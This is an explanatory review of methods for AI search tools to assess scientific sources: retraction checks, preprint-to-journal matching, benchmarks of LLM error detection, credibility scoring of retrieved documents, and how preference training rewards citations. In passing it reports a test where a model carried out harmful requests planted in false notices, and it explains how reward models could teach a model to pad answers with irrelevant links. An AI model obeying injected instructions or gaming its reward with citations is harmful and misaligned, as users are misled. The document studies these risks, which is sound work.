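Crossref, the DOI registration agency, makes this fairly easy. Its public database now includes the retractions collected by Retraction Watch, and Crossref gives example queries for a single DOI and for every retraction on record. A sensible check would have four steps:

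1. Find the paper's DOI, or match its title and authors if the page doesn't give one.
2. Search for notices about that DOI, and read whether each one is a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction.
3. Look for other versions of the paper and check those too.
4. If a lookup fails, record the status as unknown.

The second step requires some care because a retraction usually has its own notice. Crossref's *Registering updates* explains that publishers typically don't modify the original document when they make a significant update. The notice's record names the affected article in a field called "update-to", and Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page says that another field shows whether the information came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. Searching by other details can miss many retractions. A user on Crossref's forum who looked for retractions by Australian authors in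 2022 found only three, possibly because the query searched the notices' records, which may not list the authors' affiliations.

Retraction records are also incomplete. When Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023, publishers had registered about 14,000 retractions with Crossref and Retraction Watch had listed about 43,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Together they covered around 50,000, so publishers had not registered about 36,000 of these and Retraction Watch had not listed about 7,000. A tool should check both sources, though it will still miss retractions that neither has recorded.

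A false retraction label can harm honest authors. Portenoy (2024) acknowledged in *Retractions data update* that OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, had wrongly marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern. OpenAlex corrected the error, but any tool that had copied the labels would have needed to update them too.

Papers without DOIs are harder to look up. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents a program for checking scientific manuscripts, reports that most of the false alarms came from PDFs whose references had no DOIs. It also reports that simple title searches matched references to the wrong papers and that some database lookups failed without an error message. If a retraction search fails this way, a poorly designed tool could treat the empty result as evidence that the paper is in good standing.

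The lack of a retraction is weak evidence that a paper is sound, because journals can take years to retract a paper and probably never retract most flawed ones.

### Finding the published version

A preprint's Crossref record can include a link to the journal article, and many preprint servers show the same link on the preprint's page. For example, the preprint page for the study by Labenbacher and colleagues links to the final article but still carries a warning that the submission has not been peer-reviewed. A tool that read only the warning would underrate the study.

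A preprint may have been published even if it has no link to a journal version, particularly if its title changed before publication. Following a link can reveal a retraction, because a journal may retract its version while the preprint remains online without a notice.

A preprint and its published version usually make much the same claim. Researchers used a language model to compare the abstracts of 72,644 bioRxiv preprints with those of the published articles, and it classified the main claim as substantially changed in about 10% of pairs. Nature's *Think preprints are unreliable?* (2026) reports that papers first posted as preprints were retracted at roughly half the rate of other papers, possibly because careful researchers are more likely to post preprints.

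The 10% may be too low. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, notes that the model was apparently given both abstracts when picking claims to compare. It may have favoured claims that appeared in both, and so missed some that the authors had dropped or replaced. The comparison also covers only abstracts, so it could miss a corrected analysis that left the conclusion unchanged. It leaves out preprints that never reached a journal, a limitation stressed in a second review on PREreview, so it doesn't measure how well peer review rejects bad papers.

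Fellows of ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in biology, tried a more direct comparison. They asked four language models to compare the quality and rigour of six preprints with those of the peer-reviewed versions. ASAPbio's *Data Supplement for Interim Findings from an Investigation into LLM Responses* (2026) contains the models' outputs, the list of pairs and a scoring rubric. But in spring 2026 the open-access advocate Peter Suber noted that the fellows had not yet analysed this comparison, and no results seem to have appeared since. Even once analysed, six pairs would be too few to settle much. Suber also asks whether models give preprints and reviewed articles equal weight when they answer research questions, which the fellows' comparison wouldn't test.

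### How many errors models catch

Researchers usually test how well a model detects errors by planting mistakes in real papers and counting how many it reports. Results in these tests range from very poor to impressive.

At the low end, two older open-weight models caught 12.1% of the 145 errors that Alharbi (2026) planted in 55 machine-learning papers for *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised this to 22.2%. The models also gave rejected papers scores of 7 or more out of 10, where human reviewers had averaged 3.4. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. However, changing the authors' affiliations made no difference to the scores, which fits the small weight for affiliation in the prestige experiment by Jinadu and colleagues.

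Newer models do far better. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 arXiv preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
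|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Designers of search tools can't assume that a model able to find errors will do so when a user just asks a question. Gemini found more than three times as many errors in the same papers when given detailed instructions.

Misrepresented references were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, always retrieves the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded papers from arXiv but never did. In machine learning, always retrieving the cited papers gave no advantage, perhaps because the models already had knowledge of the literature.

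AI tools are also weak at noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, including the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. If the team behind the magnesium preprint had measured sleep in ten ways and reported only the one that improved, a model might not detect that the other nine were missing.

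Planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and some aren't errors at all. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors and judged only 33 to be clearly valid. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science papers that had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts, uses more computation on the difficult ones and merges the reports, found 26. Some of these corrections may have been in the model's training data, though Thelwall's results suggest that this wouldn't have helped much.

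### When models find errors everywhere

A high detection rate is of little use if the model also flags sound papers. Thelwall gave the same three models the full text of published articles from eight journals and asked whether the research methods contained "clear errors", with instructions to leave out anything uncertain. Gemma reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal. For GPT OSS, the share ranged from 58% in a humanities journal to 95% in a sustainability journal, and for DeepSeek, from 58% to 86%.

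Thelwall checked some of the claims in 30 articles by hand. Some were wrong, some were trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and two were plausible but too complex to settle. Gemma's verdict is almost no help in judging a particular paper, because Gemma would have given nearly any other paper the same verdict.

The November benchmark gives a more favourable picture. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics preprints before anyone planted errors in them, or about seven per paper. A panel of models and automatic checks judged only 2.8% of these clearly false. If that is right, ordinary preprints contain plenty of real faults, and it is more useful to ask whether any of them would change the conclusion. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, the judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

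Authors who tried Google's tool rated its accuracy lower than the judges rated Skepthical's. At a theoretical computer science conference, 56% of respondents said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual, as did 65% at a machine-learning conference. Most still found it helpful, because an author can quickly dismiss a bad objection, which someone asking an AI search tool about magnesium usually can't do.

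Suppose 30% of preprints like the magnesium one have a flaw that would overturn the result, and a checker catches 70% of such flaws but wrongly rejects 10% of sound papers. The chance that the preprint has such a flaw falls to 12.5% if it passes the check and rises to 75% if it fails. If the checker instead rejected 99% of both flawed and sound papers, a failed check would leave the chance at 30%.

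Even an excellent checker sees only what the authors wrote, so an invented trial with consistent numbers could pass.

### Judgements of correctness and originality

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) tested whether a model's rating of a paper predicts publication in a top journal. They had GPT-4o referee papers from leading 2024 finance meetings, which took place after its training data ended, and recorded which papers appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. Of the 276 papers they analysed, 6.5% did. A paper with an overall score one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals, after adjusting for the authors' standing.

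The predictive power came from the model's scores for correctness and clarity of writing, while its scores for originality and significance had none. GPT-5's correctness scores were also predictive and its originality scores were not, and a smaller test with 41 accounting papers found the same.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models "can check whether research is right, but not whether it matters". The first claim goes further than their evidence. They measured whether papers were published, and a correctness score could predict that without identifying correct papers, for example by rewarding the thorough presentation that editors also like. The second claim is uncertain because 6.5% of 276 is only about 18 papers, too few to reliably detect a modest effect of originality. All the papers had also already been accepted for selective meetings, which probably removed many of the unoriginal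 ones.

Elsewhere, models' scores have been poor predictors of reviewers' opinions. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found correlations of about 0.15 at best when open-weight models scored ideas from abstracts. With full papers, the models were most accurate on the ones that people rated highly and least accurate on the ones rated lowest, which are the ones a tool must identify to filter out bad research.

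### Predicting whether a preprint will be published

Some researchers want to use such scores to decide how much a preprint should count in a systematic review, a study that gathers all the evidence on a question. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Inclusive Systematic Reviews*, developed a method called AutoConfidence, which estimates a preprint's chance of publication. It works as follows:

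1. A program collects medRxiv preprints on heart disease and related conditions, and finds out which ones journals later published.
2. GPT-4o reads each preprint and scores its originality, significance, presentation, depth and interest to readers from 1 to 10.
3. Another model converts the title and abstract into a long list of numbers that represents their meaning, which the program reduces to four.
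4. A statistical model learns how these features relate to publication. One version also uses the number of times people viewed or downloaded the preprint in its first three months.
5. The result is a probability of publication for each new preprint.

The main statistical model allows for the fact that an unpublished preprint may simply be recent. It separates the probability π that a journal will ever publish the preprint from S(t), the probability that a preprint destined for publication is still waiting at time t:

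probability of being unpublished at time t = π × S(t) + (1 − π)

Suppose π, the chance that a preprint ever reaches a journal, is 70%, and half of the preprints that will eventually be published are still unpublished after a year. The probability that a given preprint is unpublished after a year is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 65%. If it is still unpublished at that point, its chance of ever reaching a journal has fallen from 70% to 0.35/0.65, or 54%.

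Reviewers can use the estimate as a cut-off, for example by including only preprints with at least a 70% chance of publication, or as a weight. In the magnesium trials, the journal trial found no benefit in 200 adults and the preprint found a benefit of 15 minutes in 60. The average weighted by sample size is 3.5 minutes, and halving the preprint's weight reduces it to 2 minutes. (Reviewers would in practice weight by precision and might not combine such different groups of people.) But the preprint deserves its full weight if it is sound and none if it is fraudulent, so halving its weight is wrong in both cases. Showing the result with and without the preprint, which Yang and colleagues also suggest, would be clearer.

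The predictions are only moderately accurate. When comparing a published preprint with an unpublished one, the best version assigned the published one a higher probability of publication about 75% of the time. Its yes-or-no predictions were right for 69% of preprints, but always guessing "unpublished" would have been right for 67% of the same preprints.

The training data also make the probabilities hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues kept published preprints only if they had appeared in a journal in the top quarter of its field with an impact factor of at least 5. This left 385 published preprints and 698 unpublished ones, so 36% of the sample was published. They cite an earlier study in which 77% of medRxiv preprints reached a journal within two years. The method may therefore underestimate the chance of publication in an ordinary journal, and a 70% cut-off could exclude many preprints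 that respectable journals would accept.

GPT-4o gave the published preprints higher scores on all five qualities, including originality, which seems to conflict with the finance study. But all the preprints dated from before September 2023, and this version of GPT-4o has training data up to October 2023, which could include some of the published articles.

### Publication as a stand-in for truth

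Predicted publication is some evidence of a preprint's quality. Reviewers reject some bad papers, so a preprint that resembles accepted work is probably somewhat better than one that doesn't. But the prediction must be weaker evidence than publication, because no reviewer has yet examined the paper. In the earlier example, acceptance doubled the preprint's likelihood ratio from 3 to 6, so a prediction of acceptance should raise it by less than that.

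The most serious problem is that journals also choose papers for reasons other than truth, and they tend to prefer positive and surprising results. If two equally careful teams posted preprints on magnesium and only one found a benefit, that team's preprint would probably have a better chance of publication. Weighting the preprints by that chance would make magnesium look more effective than it is. Systematic reviewers include unpublished work partly to avoid this bias, so the method could undo one of the main benefits of including preprints. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that journal-based measures may reinforce publication bias.

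Prestige can influence a tool's judgments in the same way. QED Science sells a tool meant to pick the top 1% of preprints. The company says that judging papers only on originality and validity reduces bias, according to Nature's *This AI tool claims to pick the top 1% of preprints* (2026). In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman objects that the resulting list reproduces the usual hierarchy of institutions because the system learned from experts within that hierarchy. Famous institutions may also produce more of the best work, so the list alone can't show whether the tool is biased. Testing the scores against later replications would be more informative.

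An AI search tool needs these forecasts less than a systematic reviewer might think. It can look up whether a journal has published a preprint from three years ago. If the preprint is from last month, the tool can report the result as unreviewed and focus on checking the methods.

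## Giving retrieved documents credibility scores

Search systems choose documents mainly for their relevance, so developers who want credibility to affect an answer have to add a way for it to do so. They can filter or describe the sources, take a vote among them weighted by each source's record, or adjust the model's attention to each document. All of these methods require a credibility judgement for each source, and it has proved harder to make good judgements than to use them.

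### Ratings and descriptions of outlets

A Google search on whether the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on terrorism returned conflicting reports. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had, while the BBC reported that he called the story fake. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, present CONFACT, a dataset of 611 claims with conflicts like this one. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and kept the claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages among the top ten Google results.

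They took their information about sources from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for bias and accuracy. If the site had no rating for an outlet, they marked that outlet's background as missing. In a second version, a language model filled these gaps by searching for the outlet's publisher and any history of misinformation, then writing a description.

The researchers used this information in three ways:

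- **Filtering** removes pages from outlets with low credibility before the system picks passages.
- **Reweighting** ranks each passage by relevance + β × credibility, where β sets how much credibility counts.
- **Description** gives the model each passage along with the background of its outlet, and leaves the weighing to the model.

The table shows how often three models answered correctly when they used the website's ratings and answered directly.

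| What the model received | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about outlets | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Filtered pages | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Reweighted passages | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Passages with descriptions | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Filtering made almost no difference, and reweighting made the results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible outlets don't always have the most relevant evidence, and that a model may need to have a misleading page in its input to classify the claim as misinformation.

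Descriptions raised accuracy by only one or two points. When the models reasoned step by step, descriptions changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.5 points. The correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims, so always answering "no" would have scored 79.5%. Only Mistral with descriptions scored higher, by a small margin.

Wrong ratings did more damage when used for filtering than when used in descriptions. When the language model filled the gaps in the ratings, filtering lowered Llama's accuracy from 71.4% to 67.1%, while descriptions still raised it to 75.0%. A model can disregard a doubtful description, whereas filtering removes a wrongly rated page before the model can read it.

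A fixed table of source types is a simpler way to score documents. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply a document's relevance by 0.95 if it is peer-reviewed, 0.75 if it comes from established news, 0.50 if it is a blog post and 0.35 if its type is unknown. A blog post with a relevance of 0.9 therefore scores 0.45, just below the 0.475 of a peer-reviewed article with a relevance of 0.5.

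The researchers tested this on ten health queries and 120 documents, including ten misleading ones they wrote themselves. The share of on-topic documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. Misleading documents still filled 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, even though all had low-weight labels. They were harder to keep out when the researchers gave them the labels of more trusted types.

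A language model can also supply the score. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had five models rate web addresses without seeing the pages, then answer 120 yes-or-no questions from the best-rated of ten real pages. Keeping only one page raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 58.3% to 76.7%, and the other four gained 6 to 15 points.

This is far better than filtering did in CONFACT, perhaps because the conditions favoured it. Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which obscure sites are prone to mislead, and deliberately mixed well-known and obscure sites. Filtering by reputation should work less well when a little-known researcher has the best evidence.

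### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, avoid outside ratings altogether. Their method needs only documents sorted by source and a set of test questions, and it doesn't need the correct answers:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, have a language model write one answer per source from that source's documents alone, or "I don't know". The answer with the largest total weight wins.
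3. Calculate each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that match the winners. Leave out every "I don't know".
4. Give each source a new weight, v, and return to step 2 until the weights settle:

v = N × w − 1

N is the number of sources. If there are three, a source that matches the winning answers a third of the time gets a weight of 0. One that matches less often gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer. When a user later asks a question, the system takes a weighted vote among the four most reliable sources that have relevant documents.

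Suppose sources A, B and C each answer ten questions. A and B agree on the first five, A and C agree on the next four, and B and C agree on the last. On each question, the third source gives a different answer.

| | A | B | C | Question 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B and C win, 2 to 1 |
| Reliability after round 1 | 90% | 60% | 50% | |
| Weights in round 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A wins, 1.7 to 1.3 |
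| Reliability after round 2 | 100% | 50% | 40% | |
| Weights afterwards | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A still wins, 2.0 to 0.7 |

In the second round, A's answer to question 10 replaces the one B and C gave, because A has the best record. If B and C were right, the method has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and raised A's reliability to 100% because of it.

To test the method, Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources, some right 90% of the time and the others 10%. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

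| Unreliable sources (of 9) | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

The design of the test made it possible for the method to work even with seven unreliable sources out of nine. GPT-4o mini wrote nine wrong answers to each question, and each unreliable source picked one at random, so the seven unreliable sources seldom agreed with one another, while the two reliable ones usually did. The test leaves out copying, which is how real falsehoods spread.

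The researchers also used Google News to test the method on real claims by two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. It estimated the politicians' reliability at 18% and 54%, compared with 17% and 61% based on fact-checkers' verdicts. For the X account, it estimated 66%, compared with a true figure of 74%. The method judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the account's posts, because fewer other sources had covered such recent news. Hwang and colleagues expect specialised topics to be difficult for the same reason, and most new research is on specialised topics.

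In *CrEst*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure agreement between retrieved documents without test questions. They give higher scores to documents whose meaning is close to that of the others, but acknowledge that this can favour unreliable documents when these make up more than half of the results.

### Changing the model's attention

A model won't necessarily act on a credibility score. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 48% of the harmful requests in false notices about logistics, despite giving the notices low credibility ratings. One way to address this is to build the score into the model's calculations.

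A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, components called attention heads determine how much the model draws on each of the others. The method in Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, reduces the attention that some of these heads pay to documents with low scores. It first puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

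In the selected heads, it multiplies the attention on each document's tokens by the document's scaled score, then adjusts the results to add up to 1. The user's question keeps a scaled score of 1. If the journal article on magnesium scores 8, the preprint 6 and the blog post 4, their scaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. A head that had split its attention 30%, 40% and 30% among them would now split it 60%, 40% and 0%.

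Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and Deng and colleagues select the ones that do most to spread false claims:

1. They give the model a question, several accurate documents and one false document, and record the probability that it assigns to the false document's answer.
2. They set one head's attention to the false document to zero and measure the probability again. The drop is that head's effect.
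3. They average each head's effect over 100 questions and rank the heads.
4. They use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to adjust.

Most attention heads had almost no effect, but choosing which ones to adjust still mattered for Llama 3. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 64.4% to 51.5% when the researchers adjusted all of its heads. The other two models they tested lost much less accuracy.

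With four accurate documents, Llama 3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions correctly. Adding one false document cut this to 36.8%. The methods for limiting the damage did better with perfect scores than with scores from GPT-3.5:

| Method | Perfect scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model the scores | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Removing low-scored documents | Not tested | 57.7% |
| Changing attention | 64.4% | 62.2% |

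GPT-3.5 also wrote the false documents, so its scores may not show how well it would judge misinformation from other sources. Another weakness is that the scaling formula depends only on how the documents compare with one another. If three documents score 9, 9 and 8, the selected heads give no weight to the third, although its score is nearly as high as the others. Other heads can still use it, so the effect is milder than removing the document.

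*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results in a retest. It used questions that require facts from several documents and added one false document to each question. When a language model supplied the scores, changing attention did worse than removing low-scored documents in seven of nine comparisons, better in one and the same in one. This may be because a low score on one necessary document is enough to break a chain of reasoning.

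Jiang and colleagues score individual facts rather than whole documents. They split each document into short statements, such as "Albert Einstein, was the first recipient in 1921 of, the Nobel Prize in Physics", and have a language model rate each one from 0 to 10. The system then looks for a chain of relevant, credible statements that answers the question. With Llama 3, the better of their two versions answered 40.3% of questions correctly on one dataset, compared with 38.6% for removing documents. With perfect scores, it reached 53.4%, so many of its errors came from inaccurate scoring.

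Scoring individual facts is appealing for research because a paper can be right about its methods and wrong about its conclusion. But the scorer relies largely on what it learned in training. It can recognise that Einstein didn't win the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but its training data won't include last month's magnesium trial. Hwang and colleagues make a similar objection to *CrAM*, pointing out that retrieval is meant to supply knowledge the model lacks.

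Changing attention also requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't do it with most commercial models. A plain instruction may sometimes work better anyway. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), telling a model to weigh only the evidence in an article reduced the pull of the outlet's name by 89%, compared with 41% for an intervention inside the network. ("Training and instructing models to assess sources" covers instructions and fine-tuning.)

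### Scores based on the paper itself

Few of these methods have been tested on scientific papers. One exception is *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which answers medical questions from PubMed articles. It gives each article 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then assesses the article's methods, including randomisation and possible bias.

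Next, the system uses a formula from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies, to find the articles that contribute most to disagreement. It removes these unless their reliability scores are high enough. Finally, it favours studies whose participants, treatments and outcomes match the patient in the question.

On one set of exam questions, four small models scored 2.4 to 5.3 points higher with this system than without any useful evidence. Sun and colleagues' headline gain of 11.4 points is measured against a less careful way of selecting evidence, which made one model do worse than it did with no evidence. They also report the best of four settings for their system but tested only one for the models without evidence, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

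Removing outliers is risky. If nine small trials found that magnesium helps and one excellent trial didn't, the search tool would discard the excellent trial unless the language model detected its quality.

A system could also grade a paper's design without comparing it with other papers. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, used language models to grade 4,347 papers, mostly randomised trials, on eight qualities such as statistical power, preregistration and selective reporting. Each judgement links to the passage behind it so that readers can check it, and the system also uses the trial's registration and protocol. Vowels and Cummins conclude that grading this many papers is feasible, which doesn't establish that the grades are correct.

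An easier signal to check is whether a paper's reference list includes retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, studied 10.5 million biomedical papers and found that those citing an already retracted paper had roughly three times the odds of later retraction, compared with papers from the same journal and year. If one in 1,000 papers without such a citation is later retracted, about three in 1,000 with one will be. Such a citation justifies looking more closely at a paper, but it is a poor reason to exclude it. Most papers that journals later retract don't cite an already retracted paper.

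The sources of the false claims in all these tests affect how far the results apply to real searches:

| Test | Where the scores came from | Where the false claims came from |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | A ratings website, sometimes with a language model | Real web pages |
| Yao and colleagues | A language model's view of the address | Real web pages |
| Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | A fixed table of source types | Documents written for the test |
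| Hwang and colleagues | Agreement between sources | GPT-4o mini, plus a small check on real claims |
| Adila and colleagues | Similarity between documents | Retrieved pages, some with the right answer swapped for another word |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-3.5, or perfect scores | GPT-3.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | A language model, or perfect scores | A language model |
| Sun and colleagues | Publication type, date and methods | No false claims added to the PubMed articles |

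Weighted votes and changed attention showed their largest gains in tests that used artificial misinformation. Researchers can control exactly what is false in artificial documents, but these documents usually contradict a well-known fact. A weak preprint is harder to judge because there may be no settled answer to compare it with.

### Sources with no track record

Suppose the magnesium preprint came from a newly opened account. The ratings website covers news outlets, so it would have no information about the account's background. A score based on the web address would be the same for every account on the server. The fixed table has no entry for preprints, so the paper might count as "unknown" and get a weight of 0.35. The same text on a blog would get 0.50, which makes little sense.

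The voting method can't score the account until it has answered a test question, because its reliability would be 0 divided by 0. After one answer, its reliability would be either 0% or 100%. A sensible fix is to give new accounts an imaginary record. If sources on the server are right 70% of the time on average, a new account could start with seven matches out of ten. One real match would raise its reliability to 8/11, or 73%, and one mismatch would lower it to 7/11, or 64%. As the account answered more questions, its real record would gradually outweigh the imaginary one.

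When an account reports a new finding, other sources may be unable to answer a test question about it. The account's own answer then counts as a match by default, so someone who posted only made-up claims on subjects nobody else had covered could earn a perfect record.

Changing a model's attention according to credibility scores can nearly exclude a document just because its credibility is uncertain. If a cautious scorer gives the new account a neutral 5 while the other documents get 8 and 9, its scaled score is 0. A system should therefore record "unknown" separately from "unreliable", and use the paper's own methods and data to decide which applies.

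A good blog post without an outlet rating faces similar problems. If a statistician's post found an arithmetic error in the journal's magnesium trial and showed the corrected calculation, a filter that treats missing ratings as bad ones would still discard it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected academic blog can have a lower link-based ranking than a mainstream news aggregator while being more authoritative on its subject. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the general trade-off between a collection of trusted sources, which can't cover every question, and the open web, which covers nearly everything at uneven quality.

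Describing the outlet as "unrated" would be much better than filtering, because the model could still follow the arithmetic. A scorer that reads the post could also rate it highly, though it might rate a fluent but mistaken post just as highly. The voting method would treat the statistician worst, because the first person to report an error disagrees with everyone who has repeated it. Each correct objection would lower the blog's estimated reliability until other sources made the same correction.

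Copied pages have the opposite effect, because they make a source look better supported than it is. Suppose that in the earlier example C had copied B. The two would agree on all ten questions and win every vote. B and C would reach a reliability of 100% and a weight of 2, while A, which agrees with B on only five questions, would fall to 50% and a weight of 0.5, and further rounds would not change these values. The method assumes that sources make their mistakes independently, so one copy among three sources is enough to make it fail. The similarity scores in *CrEst* have the same weakness, since ten copies of the magnesium preprint would be very similar to one another.

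Outlet ratings don't detect copying either. Filtering by them would remove copies on disreputable sites but keep those on reputable ones, where each would look like separate support. If the scores were used to change attention instead, the selected heads would ignore all ten copies if each scored 8 and the journal article scored 9, but would ignore the journal article if the scores were reversed.

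A system would do better to trace the ten pages to the preprint and score the preprint once. Tracing them is fairly easy when they share a DOI or long passages of text, but Metales and colleagues found that it is much harder when a language model has reworded the pages.

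## Training and instructing models to assess sources

Most credibility scores are added to a finished model. Developers can also train the model itself to judge sources, or give it written instructions for doing so. Training rewards some answers over others, so what a model learns about sources depends on which answers its graders prefer. Ordinary users, when they are the graders, seem to like citations whether or not the cited pages support the answer.

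### What users vote for

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a public website from March to May 2025. Visitors asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed search-augmented models and could vote for the answer they preferred. The dataset contains 24,069 conversations with 13 models, and 12,652 votes.

To find out which features go with winning, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model a strength and adds a term for each feature of the answers:

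log-odds that answer A beats answer B = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (feature in A − feature in B)

A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win.

| Feature | β |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citing technology sites, such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 |
| Citing community platforms, such as Substack | 0.061 |
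| Citing social media | 0.057 |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 |

The features are normalised, so one unit does not equal one citation. An answer one unit ahead on citations would beat an otherwise equal answer about 55% of the time, while an answer one unit ahead on Wikipedia would win about 48% of the time. Either effect is easy to miss in a single vote, but a model trained on thousands of votes could learn it.

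Voting against an answer that cites Wikipedia may be reasonable. The researchers read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news. In one case, the winning answer to a question about sports news cited a news outlet with more recent information. Substack's small advantage could help careful and careless self-published analyses equally.

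The researchers also checked whether citations win votes only when they support the answer. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims and compared every claim with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters gave them nearly equal credit. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though there may have been too few to detect one.

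Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. People may have voted for answers with many irrelevant citations because those answers were longer or more thorough.

### Experiments on trust

Experiments can separate the effect of citations on trust from the effect of the rest of the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search on the answer, and others got links from earlier participants' questions.

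Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The abstract describes this as a rise in trust even with random citations, which is generous for such a small difference. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

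Participants could see a citation's address by hovering over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. They trusted those answers less, but checking may not have been the cause, because no one was assigned to check. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, as the researchers' theory predicts. Seeing a random link didn't noticeably reduce participants' trust in later answers.

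*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that gives better evidence on bad citations. Li and Aral showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, including how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Adding reference links raised trust, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones.

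The two experiments' results may differ because of how the bad links looked. A link from someone else's question can look out of place from its address alone, whereas an invented reference can seem right until someone tries to open it.

Neither experiment compared good sources with poor ones, so neither shows whether people would trust an answer about magnesium more if it cited the journal article instead of the engineer's blog.

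### How votes could teach a model to add citations

Developers commonly turn such preferences into training in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer.
3. The language model writes many answers, and training makes the kinds that get high predicted scores more likely.

Suppose one answer about magnesium cites the journal trial and the preprint, while another cites both and adds links to four supplement shops. If voters tend to pick the second, the reward model can learn to score answers higher for having more links, regardless of where the links lead. The language model can then raise its score by adding links, which is much easier than finding better evidence.

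*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) traces this kind of training back at least to WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that browsed the web and whose reward came from human preferences over cited answers. But no experiment seems to have shown that such training makes an AI search tool choose worse sources.

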